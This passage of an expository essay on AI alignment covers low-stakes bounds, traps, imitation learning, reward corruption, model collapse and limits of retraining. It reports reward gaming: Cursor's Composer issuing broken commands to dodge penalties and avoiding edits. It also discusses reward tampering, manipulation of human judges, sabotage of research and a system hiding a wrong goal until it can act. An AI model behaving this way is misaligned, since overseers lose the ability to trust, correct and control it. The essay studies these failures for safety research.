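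Other participants doubted that the theorem is very informative about sensible agents. One argued that people explore safely all the time. Someone trying a new dish doesn't know whether it will taste good but is confident that it isn't poisonous. An agent with a good model of the world could likewise experiment only where it is unsure of the reward but sure that no permanent harm will follow. Another objected that the agent in the theorem has to prepare for universes whose laws of physics change tomorrow, which nobody needs to do. The author answered that even under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must either risk destruction or give up knowledge and possibly a better policy.

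The objectors are right that an agent with good knowledge doesn't need to try everything. But the dish example assumes that the diner already knows what food is like, and most people learned that from others. In the switch example, Bayes-optimality determines what to do at each value of *q*, and the disagreement is over where a trustworthy *q* comes from. The case for outside guidance is stronger when the agent would otherwise have to learn *q* by trying a possibly fatal switch itself.

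### Learners that can go bankrupt

In some simpler problems, a learner can see how close it is to ruin, and exact results are possible. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a learner that starts with a budget *B* and repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown odds. Each choice changes the budget by −1, 0 or +1, and the learner must stop for good if the budget reaches zero. The budget might be an investor's capital, or the limit on harm that an ethics committee sets for a clinical trial.

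One test case has three actions and a budget, B, of 9. If an action gains 1 more often than it loses 1, the probability that playing it forever leads to ruin is (probability of losing 1 ÷ probability of gaining 1)ᴮ. Otherwise, ruin is certain.

| Action | Loses 1 | No change | Gains 1 | Average gain | Ruin if played for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.8⁹ = 13.4% |
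| B | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5⁹ = 0.2% |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | certain |

Action A earns the most but B is far safer, so a learner that knew the odds would start with B and switch to A once it had built up reserves. A learner that doesn't know them can divide its budget equally and play each action only until that action has used up its share of 3. It is ruined only if all three shares run out, which happens with probability 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1 = 6.4%. Riou and colleagues prove that any policy with a lower probability of ruin than this kind of rule for some sets of actions has a higher one for others. Similarly, for any policy, there are odds under which another policy earns more reward, by an amount proportional to time.

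Dividing the budget can lead the learner to abandon the best action after a short run of bad luck. The researchers' improved algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, therefore starts with the cautious rule and allows more exploration each time the learner's reserves pass a new threshold. The added risk of ruin is tiny, because the learner explores freely only when it has enough in reserve to absorb the losses. Ordinary bandit algorithms instead explore most at the start, when a learner with a small budget is most vulnerable.

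In 200 simulated runs of up to 20,000 rounds, Thompson sampling went bankrupt in 30% of runs, UCB (a standard optimistic algorithm) in 10%, a cautious algorithm that always kept to the divided budget in 5.5%, and EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE in 4.5%. The last two differed by only two runs, but their rewards were clearly different. The cautious algorithm often stayed with a poor action to the end and earned about as little reward as Thompson sampling, while EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE earned the most.

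These results depend on two features that the untried switch lacks. The learner always knows its remaining budget, and no single choice can reduce that budget by more than 1. A learner whose budget exceeds the number of rounds left therefore can't be ruined and can explore freely.

The designer still has to choose how much reward to give up for a better chance of survival. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) represents that choice with a parameter, λ, which sets how much weight the algorithm gives to avoiding ruin. In its simulations, more runs survived as λ increased, until survival levelled off and the algorithm was optimizing for almost nothing else.

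## When is retraining on mistakes enough?

Many AI systems do work in which no single decision can cause much harm. Paul Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) states a condition under which retraining on mistakes is enough for such work. In a *low-stakes setting*, no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system is important.

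### A bound on the total loss

Christiano describes the stakes with two quantities, ρ and *k*. ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause if the system behaves well afterwards. In a workshop where the machine can jam but not break, ρ is 10. The *latency*, *k*, is the number of decisions the system makes after an error before retraining changes its behaviour. If a controller makes 1,000 decisions a day and its owner retrains it every night, *k* is about 1,000.

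The goal is for the system to fall short of an aligned system, one that is about as capable and does what people want, by at most O(ρ*k*√*T*) over *T* decisions. The O stands for an unknown constant factor, which the numbers below leave out. The product ρ*k* is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as *T* grows.

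Suppose each decision is worth 1, ρ is 1, and the system makes 100 million decisions, so that √*T* is 10,000. With a latency of 1,000, the bound is 10 million, a tenth of the total value. With a latency of 10,000, the bound is 100 million, so even a system that achieved nothing would stay within it. More decisions help in this case, because after 10 billion of them a latency of 10,000 gives a bound of a tenth of the total.

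Running the system longer doesn't help if there is a trap. An action that breaks the machine destroys all the remaining value, which at the start is *T*. With ρ = *T*, the bound becomes *kT*√*T*, which exceeds the total value for any latency, and by more the longer the system runs. For 100 million decisions and a latency of 1, the bound is ten thousand times the total. Much smaller disasters also make the bound useless. In the same example, it reaches the total if one decision can lose 10,000, or 0.01% of the total.

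A useless bound doesn't mean the system will fail, since a controller may never touch the overload protection. But the argument gives no reason to expect this, and Heaven or Hell shows that no other argument can either, unless the learner has another source of information.

### How the argument works

We can compare a series of runs in the workshop. In the first run, an aligned controller makes every decision. In the second, the actual controller makes the first decision and the aligned one makes the rest. Each later run gives the actual controller one more decision, until it makes them all in the last run. Neighbouring runs differ only in which controller makes one decision, so the expected gap between them is at most ρ. The total loss is the sum of these gaps.

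If the controller jams the machine twice, two gaps are 10 each, the rest are 0, and the total is 20. If it breaks the machine at step 100 of 1,000, the gap at that step is 900 and all later gaps are 0, because no later decision can change the outcome. Lenient measures of regret leave out most of this loss, but this measure assigns all of it to the decision that caused it.

The learner's task is now to keep a sum of separate losses small, which is the subject of *online learning* theory. A standard method is gradient descent. After each loss, the learner moves its settings a small step in the direction that would have reduced that loss. If the losses are *convex*, meaning roughly that their graphs are bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms, the regret after *T* steps is at most

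*D*²/(2η) + η*G*²*T*/2,

where η is the step size, *D* is the distance between the two settings farthest apart, and *G* is the steepest slope. With small steps the learner takes long to reach good settings, which makes the first term large. With big steps it overreacts to each new loss, which makes the second term large. The best compromise, η = *D*/(*G*√*T*), gives a regret of at most *DG*√*T*. The quantity ρ enters through the slope, since a decision that can cost more makes the loss steeper.

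This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that changes abruptly, so the learner doesn't need to foresee changes. The standard theorem compares the learner with the best fixed settings, but Christiano's aligned system improves along with the actual system. He expects similar methods to cover that case. He also works through the argument only for a latency of 1 and considers longer latencies much the same.

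### What the argument takes for granted

The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. Christiano concedes this but argues that a similar bound is still likely. He reasons that if gradient descent fails to find the best settings, it handicaps an aligned network as much as any other, so the fair comparison is with the best aligned network that training can find. Anyone proposing a way to align AI systems already has to explain why aligned networks aren't much harder to find than misaligned ones. He reported that the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with his argument, and said he would change his view if other experiments contradicted it. His argument is a reasonable but unproven conjecture about how training behaves.

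The argument also assumes that the training process can score each decision by its true value. Nobody can do this, partly because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano therefore settles for the weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned system in expectation, given what people can know at the time. Retraining fails to achieve even this if the scores are systematically wrong. If they favour a habit that loses 0.01 of value per decision, the loss over 100 million decisions is 1 million, and it keeps growing in proportion to time because every round of retraining reinforces the habit.

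Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, ran into this problem while retraining its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two faults that the model learned. The training process originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a software tool, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall. More retraining on the same reward would have made both faults worse. Cursor's staff had to notice them and change how the training process scored the model.

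In the online discussion of Christiano's proposal, one reader argued that a system doesn't have to generalise well if it can adapt to each new situation after the fact, but that the training signal then has to be right in situations its designers never considered.

Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, said the assumption also lets designers ignore differences between past and future situations, since any errors made before retraining are tolerable. Nor do they have to worry about a system tampering with its own reward or taking over the training process. Shah didn't expect the assumption to hold in practice and saw it as a way to isolate an easier problem.

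Shah first thought that assuming the system tries to maximise the true reward would isolate the problem just as well. Christiano replied that it's unclear what this means in new situations, where several goals may fit the training data equally well, as they did for the agent in the coin game. Shah came to prefer the low-stakes assumption because it is about the world rather than the system, which makes it harder to abuse. This is also its main practical advantage, since an engineer can check what a system can damage without knowing what goal it has learned.

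### Latency and many copies

Christiano's target allows a larger penalty for latency than the best algorithms need. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound of roughly √(*T* + total delay) for convex losses, which matches the best earlier result. If feedback on every decision arrives *k* decisions late, the total delay is about *kT* and the bound is about √(*kT*).

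The reason is in the formula for gradient descent's regret. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) splits this regret into a learning term, which doesn't depend on the delay, and a drift term, which does. A learner whose feedback is *k* decisions late keeps reacting to old information, which makes the drift term about *k* times larger. The learner can compensate by taking smaller steps, which rebalances the two terms so that total regret grows by a factor of about √*k* instead of *k*.

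For 100 million decisions and ρ = 1, the bounds are these shares of the total:

| Latency | Christiano's target, *k*√*T* | Bound for convex losses, √(*kT*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 times the total | 10% |

If ρ is small, long latencies are therefore less serious than Christiano's formula implies. But the tighter bound is still proportional to ρ, so a trap makes it vacuous too.

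It also assumes that the learner finds out how a small change in its settings would have altered the loss. If the learner observes only the loss of the decision it made, Ryabchenko and colleagues' bound has an extra term of *T*^(3/4) times the square root of the number of adjustable settings. With 100 settings and 100 million decisions, this term is 10 million, a tenth of the number of decisions and more than the delay adds at a latency of 10,000.

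Latency is measured in decisions, so it grows with the number of copies of a system that are running. If one copy makes 10 decisions an hour and its developers retrain it once a day, the latency is 240 decisions. With 10,000 copies, it is 2.4 million. The copies share a network, so an input that causes an error in one can cause the same error in all of them before the update arrives.

Whether this matters depends on what the errors damage. Over a fixed period, 10,000 copies also make 10,000 times as many decisions, and the share of value lost is still at most √(*k*/*T*). If each copy serves its own users and each error spoils one answer, the errors are as tolerable as before relative to the benefits. But if the copies act on something they share, the combined loss may exceed the sum of the individual losses. For example, if one copy deletes a backup, the others remain intact, but a thousand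 copies making the same mistake may delete them all. A deployment is low-stakes only if everyone can tolerate the combined damage of all copies until the next update.

Cursor's autocompletion system shows how large latencies can be. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report over 400 million requests a day and a training cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, which is fast for the industry. Each cycle therefore covers 25 to 33 million requests. With ρ = 1 and the lower figure, Christiano's target would not limit the loss until the system had handled 625 trillion requests, which would take about 4,300 years. The tighter bound would limit the loss to 10% after six days and to 1% in under two years. Neither strictly applies to a neural network, but the work is clearly low-stakes, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion.

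Latency depends on how long an error takes to produce a signal as well as on the length of a training cycle, and changing the behaviour may take more than one update. Composer gets a new version as often as every five hours, and Jackson and colleagues say that users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect reactions to slow down as agents work alone for longer and return to the user only every few hours. Composer's broken commands produced no signal, so the latency for that fault lasted until somebody noticed it. In tests against the previous version, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, but these average changes don't show how quickly any particular fault disappeared.

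### When an expert can take over

An older version of the same result comes from research on *imitation learning*, in which a learner trains on examples of an expert performing a task and learns to predict what the expert would do in each state. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains only on states that the expert visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if such a learner errs with probability ε per step in those states, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. A single error can take it into states the expert never entered, where it has no examples to follow and may err at every remaining step.

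Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner's own mistakes decide where it needs examples:

1. The learner performs the task with its current policy.
2. The expert gives the right action for every state the learner visited.
3. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and starts again.

The extra cost is now at most about *uTε*, where ε is the error rate in states that the learner itself visits and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. *u* plays the same role as Christiano's ρ, with the expert in place of the aligned system, and the proof adds up the same series of runs.

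In a driving task of 1,000 steps, a learner with an error rate of 0.001 makes about one error per run. Suppose each step costs at most 1. If the worst error is to drift towards the edge of the road, the expert might need five steps to get back, so *u* is 5 and the extra cost is at most about 5. If an error can send the car over a cliff, *u* can be 1,000 and the bound is 1,000, the maximum cost of a whole run. Behaviour cloning has the same bound, so the expert's corrections do not improve it in this case. The theorem also requires more training rounds as *u* grows, from about 5,000 in the first case to about a million in the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

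DAgger's learner has to make mistakes to receive corrections for them. Ross and colleagues tested it on two video games and a text-recognition task, where mistakes do no harm. Training this way on a real cliff road would destroy cars.

Later work has narrowed the gap between DAgger and simple cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training objective that heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. Suppose the learner has 10,000 demonstrations of a 1,000-step task and chooses among about 22,000 candidate policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 10. Leaving out constants, the older analysis bounds cloning's shortfall relative to the expert at 1,000, and DAgger's at 5 when *u* is 5. The new bound for cloning is about 1, whatever *u* is. It requires an expert who always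 takes the same action in the same state, by a rule that doesn't change during the task and is among the candidates.

A cliff doesn't worsen this bound because the analysis treats each run as a whole. Roughly speaking, it limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert's behaviour at any point in a run to one in 1,000. Even if every departure loses the full 1,000, the average loss is about 1. The learner avoids the cliff because the expert already knew where it was, and one run in 1,000 may still go over the edge. That hardly matters over many runs of a game, but a system that gets only one run has no later runs to make up for the loss.

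Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of consulting the expert during training can improve on cloning in general, even in forgiving environments. They expect such methods to help in practice, but think the theory's assumptions are too coarse to show why. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) adds that one variant of DAgger needs no more data than cloning, even where the expert can't recover from errors. The variant's proven advantage over cloning, however, depends on mistakes that the expert can correct.

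### Disasters too rare to learn from

Retraining needs examples of the error, and a disaster may be too rare to provide any. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This is because, with a failure rate of *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, a million trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 in a million.

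In a low-stakes setting, this failure rate matters little, because 100 million decisions would produce about 300 failures, each with a loss of at most 1. If a failure is a trap, the same rate gives the system a 95% chance of falling into it within the next million decisions. So a system can pass every test and still be almost certain to fall into a trap in a deployment no longer than the test. To be confident that the chance of even one failure in 100 million decisions is below 5%, the developers would need about 6 billion trials without a failure.

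The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will face in use. A thousand copies handling nearly identical requests provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Retraining also produces a new system, and the old system's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that learners could forget a disaster because they had learned to avoid it. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action. As a DQN improves, disasters make up less and less of the recent experience it trains on. Its estimates for the dangerous states then drift, until its policy no longer keeps it from returning to them.

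In the simplest test, Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill takes small steps left or right and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A good policy only needs to turn back above a certain height. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with continued training it collapsed to a policy that always moved uphill, and it fell again. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant failure rate. Its total loss therefore grew in proportion to time, even though every failure was recoverable because the game restarted. This is indirect evidence against Christiano's expectation of a √*T* bound, since a DQN learns partly from its own estimates while his argument assumes accurate scores for each decision.

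Large penalties didn't solve the problem, because they stop working once the examples leave the learner's memory. Replaying past disasters more often didn't help either. Adding a second network, the "fear model", did help. It was trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states to predict whether a disaster was near, and the learner lost reward whenever it predicted danger. On Adventure Seeker, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, however, such learners scored higher but lost lives about as often as before. The fear model also needs some disasters to learn from.

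The networks in the two simplest tests had a single hidden layer of 128 units, so the results on how often forgetting happens are mainly of historical interest. The mechanism they exposed is still a reason to test each new version for old faults. Cursor tests every new version of Composer before release to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. Such tests can catch the return of a known fault if somebody has included a test for it.

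### Keeping the stakes low on purpose

Developers can also design a deployment so that retraining is enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system is safe to use for the company's own AI research. The main worry is that the system sabotages the research with false results. The system runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The isolation and resets limit the harm a single error can do.

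The developers retrain the system at regular intervals during use to keep the latency short. Because people may be unable to judge its work directly, two AI systems debate whether each action was right, and the outcome determines the reward. The developers check the final paper more strictly, using it only if it passes all of several debates. They must also show that updates come often enough and reach all copies.

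The plan allows for some errors, and the argument assumes that each one does as much harm as a competent, hostile system could do with it. If the system takes 10,000 actions between resets and errs in one of every 1,000, the developers have to show that ten bad actions, chosen to do the most harm, can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument fails where even a few errors can cause great harm, because online training then comes too late. They don't think that current techniques can support a strong version of the argument, even in the isolated data centre.

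One weakness is that errors that look harmless individually may add up to serious harm. A paper might mislead its readers using only true statements, and debating whether each statement is true could fail to reveal this. Buhl and colleagues expect that judging the actions taken along the way will catch some of these errors, but not all.

Christiano gave the same warning on a larger scale. He imagined a world so full of safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and thousands of small steps. No single decision by an AI system could do much damage, and people would have plenty of time to retrain it. But if they couldn't understand what the system was doing, things could still get worse step by step. The objective wouldn't measure the harm, so retraining wouldn't stop it.

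## What if a mistake damages the means of correction?

The low-stakes bound counts the value that bad decisions destroy before retraining catches up, and it assumes that retraining still works afterwards. Retraining works only if developers have a network that can still learn, feedback that reflects what people want, data that represent the world, and control over the copies in use. A mistake can damage any of these without damaging anything else.

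### Networks that stop learning

A neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn from new data, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This differs from forgetting, which affects what the network already knows. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on a sequence of thousands of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 images. The tasks stayed equally hard, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. On early tasks, it got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, a far simpler model with no hidden layers, and at some settings it did worse.

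In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of picture, with five new kinds added at a time and all the old images kept in the training set. At first, its earlier training gave it an advantage over a new network trained on the same images. After 40 kinds, the earlier training had become a handicap, and at 100 the network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

The third experiment used a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. On a floor that never changed, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed at every attempt. Each attempt began from the same standard position, with the robot's surroundings restored. Such resets protect a learner from a broken machine, but they didn't help here because the damage was in the network.

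Dohare and colleagues found that many of the network's units, its simple computing elements, had become almost inactive or duplicates of one another. Their fix, *continual backpropagation*, trains the network as usual but also tracks how much each unit contributes and occasionally replaces one of the least useful with a new, random unit. In a layer of 512 units, it replaced one about every 200 updates. The new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network has learned, and the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. With this change, the image networks kept learning, and so did the robot when the researchers also added a mild penalty on large *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

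The paper describes the loss as irreversible, which is true if ordinary training continues. Developers can still recover by discarding the network and training a new one on the old and new data together, or by going back to an earlier saved version. For a large language model, though, a new training run can cost millions of dollars. Retraining also lengthens the latency, because the faulty system either stays in use or stands idle until its replacement is ready.

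The evidence for large models is thinner. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (the count of weights, here leaving out the table that encodes the vocabulary). The models trained on eight languages in turn, for 5 billion tokens each, and then started again with the first. A token is a word or part of a word. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded it. At first, most of the models became faster at learning Vietnamese, but all of them eventually became slower. For a model with *P* parameters, the decline began after about

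1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · *P*^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The three smallest models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task aren't necessary.

The formula puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These are extrapolations well beyond the largest model tested, but they agree with an earlier result. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, gave saved versions of a model with 1 billion parameters the same further training in following instructions. The version first trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse on several tests than the version first trained on 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such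 decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity. The longer the initial training, the more damage a change of a given size does to a model's existing abilities. Smaller changes do less damage, but the model also learns less from them. If the same holds for corrections during use, fixing one fault will tend to cause more faults elsewhere as a model ages. The measured effects are small, and none resembles the robot's collapse. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that no internal symptom they checked, such as inactive units or growing weights, reliably tracked the decline, so developers would have to test directly how well a model still learns.

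### Feedback that confirms the error

Suppose the workshop controller learns from a counter of finished parts. Normal feeding produces a part on nine steps out of ten. At one unusual speed, the machine produces nothing, but its vibration makes the counter record a part at every step. The controller tries both and settles on the unusual speed because its recorded rate is higher, at 1 part per step instead of 0.9. Over 1,000 steps, the workshop gets no parts instead of 900. Retraining on the counter's readings only reinforces this choice.

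In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model this situation as an MDP with a true reward and an observed reward that may differ from it in some states. The learner sees only the observed reward, but its regret depends on the true one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading.

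The controller can leave the unusual speed at any step, and the machine works as well as ever. The environment is a communicating MDP and contains no trap. Regret still grows in proportion to time, as it would in a trap, because no reading gives the controller a reason to change.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a more careful learner, which treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward, can't do better in general. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the readings stay the same. Any learner behaves identically in both environments, and its true rewards in the two add up to the number of steps. It therefore can't do well in both, and its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The argument resembles the one for Heaven or Hell, where the agent discovers its mistake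 one step later, but here the learner never discovers it.

Both the naive learner and the careful one can miss out on nearly all the available reward even in a much easier class of problems. In these problems, the agent can always get back to every state and stay wherever it likes, most states have a decent reward, and at most two give false readings. If any of ten states might be corrupt, the learners' average regret can be 0.9 per step, because each settles in the state with the best reading, which may be false.

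The solution is to learn about a state from somewhere else, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. In the workshop, the owner could weigh the day's output in a warehouse that the vibration doesn't reach. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner that can move around freely will find the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a place certain to be reliable, or from more than 2*q* places of which at most *q* are corrupt. For example, if at most one of three places gives false readings, the majority is right.

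The designers have to supply that limit on corruption, since the readings alone can't establish it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* describes a related ambiguity that remains even when the feedback is accurate. If people send a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, a learner may conclude that they were satisfied by the reward being sent, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

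Kosoy argues that corrupted inputs and rewards, attacks on the user and harmful changes to the system itself can all be understood as traps. That description fits some cases better than others. An owner who notices the empty shelves can repair the counter, so the vibrating speed is a trap only if nobody supervises the controller. But if the system has harmed or manipulated the people who judge its work, there may be nobody left who would notice the problem.

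Kosoy proposes that, in every hypothesis the agent considers, the designers replace each corrupt state with one that has zero reward and no way out. The agent then plans as usual, and avoids the vibrating speed as it would avoid breaking the machine. This is stricter than necessary where a repair is easy, but the agent never relies on repairs. According to MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Kosoy's method of learning with an advisor keeps the reward and the advice free from tampering under certain assumptions.

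Rohin Shah doubted that focusing on traps addresses the main danger. He thought it very unlikely that an AI system would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about one that did so on purpose. Kosoy replied that most such cases also involve ignorance. A system that tampers with its own reward does so intentionally, but it also lacks the information that the reward reading will be false in the state it is about to enter. Shah still objected that the agent must start with the right hypotheses about corruption, and that supplying them may be the hardest part.

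### Data that lose the rare cases

Developers who retrain a system on material from its own use may be training it partly on its own output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes *model collapse*, which happens when each generation of models trains on text or images produced by the last. Rare cases disappear first, and the models' output becomes more and more uniform.

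Suppose one of 1,000 maintenance reports describes a rare bearing fault. A model that reproduces the frequencies it has seen writes 1,000 new reports, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new reports mentions the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. After ten generations, the chance that the fault has disappeared is about 84%. No later model can then bring it back, because the information no longer exists anywhere in the loop. In addition to sampling error, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists errors that arise because a model can't represent the data exactly or because training doesn't find the best fit.

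If the only available action is to retrain on the latest model's output, losing the bearing fault is a trap. It stops being a trap if somebody keeps the original reports and adds them to every training set, because each set then includes the fault at least once. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested this remedy and found that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. The irreversible action in this example is deleting the last copy of the original reports, which may happen long before anyone notices a decline.

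Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on an accumulating mixture still ends up worse than one trained purely on real data, because the synthetic share keeps growing. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This plateau is a much milder problem than a decline into uselessness, but it matters to developers who expect more data to keep improving their models.

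An archive can only restore what it contains, so online correction also needs fresh observations of the world. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists adding new real data in each round as a known remedy, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes anchoring the training set in real human data as the standard remedy. Both require knowing which data are real. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies showed that collapse happens but gave no procedure for judging a collection of unlabelled text. A company that recorded where its data came from can easily apply these remedies, but one that has to reconstruct this afterwards will find it much harder.

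### Copies that no update reaches

Retraining a model changes only the copies that receive the new weights. When a developer runs every copy on its own computers, it can replace them all at once. If it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the old version, and the developer cannot recall it. The same is true of stolen weights and of copies on devices that never connect to the developer's servers.

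Suppose 10,000 copies each make 1,000 decisions a day and err once in every 1,000, with a loss of 1 per error. The daily loss is 10,000. The developer corrects the fault in all but the 1% of copies it can't reach. The loss falls to 100 a day and stays there for as long as those copies run. The average loss per decision has fallen by 99%, but the total still grows in proportion to time, because the latency of correction has no upper limit for the copies the developer can't reach.

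If each error spoils only one answer, users of the old copies can switch to the new version whenever they like. But if one copy is enough to cause a disaster, correcting the other 99% only delays it. The safety argument by Buhl and colleagues also requires a developer to show that updates reach every copy, which a developer that has published its weights can't do.

Publishing a model is strictly irreversible, but it is a trap only if the harm from the old copies outweighs what people gain from them, and for many models it doesn't. People can also partly recover without changing the model, by repairing the weaknesses that the old copies exploit or limiting what the copies can access. These measures have to be kept up for as long as anyone runs the copies.

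### When no small error comes first

Even with all four means of correction intact, retraining requires an observed error. Suppose the owner wants the machine to run as fast as is safe, but the controller has learned to run it as fast as it will go. The overload protection caps the speed at a safe level, so both goals lead to the same behaviour while it is on. Then a technician switches the protection off for maintenance, and the controller runs the machine at full speed and breaks it.

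This is goal misgeneralization in a form that online correction can't fix. The coin game starts again after a mistake, but here the controller gets no more trials after the first situation in which the goals differ. This is worse than the problem of rare disasters, where more trials at least give a tighter limit on the failure rate. The owner can watch the controller for a million days with the protection on and learn nothing about what it will do with the protection off. An hour's test on a scrap machine with the protection off would teach the owner more, but the owner would first have to think of testing that case.

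In an online discussion, a reader asked whether continued training reduces this danger for *mesa-optimizers*. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses this term for learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, which may not be the one their developers intended. One researcher answered that online learning changes very little. A system that learns continuously has, at step *t*, trained on steps 1 to *t* − 1 and is now deployed on step *t*. It is as likely to have the wrong goal as if it had gone through the same training beforehand, but its training took place in the real world, where errors do damage. Correcting the system after step *t* doesn't help if the action at step *t* was catastrophic, since an outcome is catastrophic only if nobody can recover from it.

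The reader accepted this but meant, more narrowly, that a system hiding a wrong goal might be less likely to act on it if it expected rapid correction. The researcher agreed that online learning might have this effect but didn't think delay was necessarily good, because people get a warning if such a system acts early, while the damage is still recoverable.

An example with invented figures shows how much a warning can matter. Suppose a decisive situation arises on one day in 1,000, and a small, revealing error on one day in 100. If the developers notice the first small error and fully correct its cause that day, the chance that the decisive situation comes first is about 9%. If the system makes revealing errors on only one day in 10,000, that chance rises to about 91%. Although the second system looks a hundred times more reliable in everyday use, it is ten times as likely to end in disaster.

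The calculation assumes that a correction removes the cause of the error. If it removes only the visible symptom, retraining moves the system from the first case towards the second, and each round leaves fewer warnings without changing the goal. Whether this happens depends on how training generalises from the corrected cases, which the record of visible errors can't show.

The two also disagreed about what kind of assurance to aim for. The reader doubted that anyone could guarantee a system's worst-case behaviour and preferred to estimate the probability of a disaster. The researcher thought developers could give such guarantees if they could inspect a model's internal workings during training. He had made probabilistic estimates himself, but they assumed that later situations resemble earlier ones. That assumption fails in the most important case, when a system is first able to act successfully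 on a wrong goal. Another participant added that an error that disrupts the training process is decisive even if it isn't a disaster for the world, because it prevents any later correction.

Online learning also makes it harder to test for such faults in advance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that evaluators now examine a fixed version of a system, and their findings hold until the next update. A system that changes while in use has no fixed version to examine, so a developer that relies on continuous correction to catch small errors has less assurance about large ones.

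## Can a learner avoid traps by asking for help?

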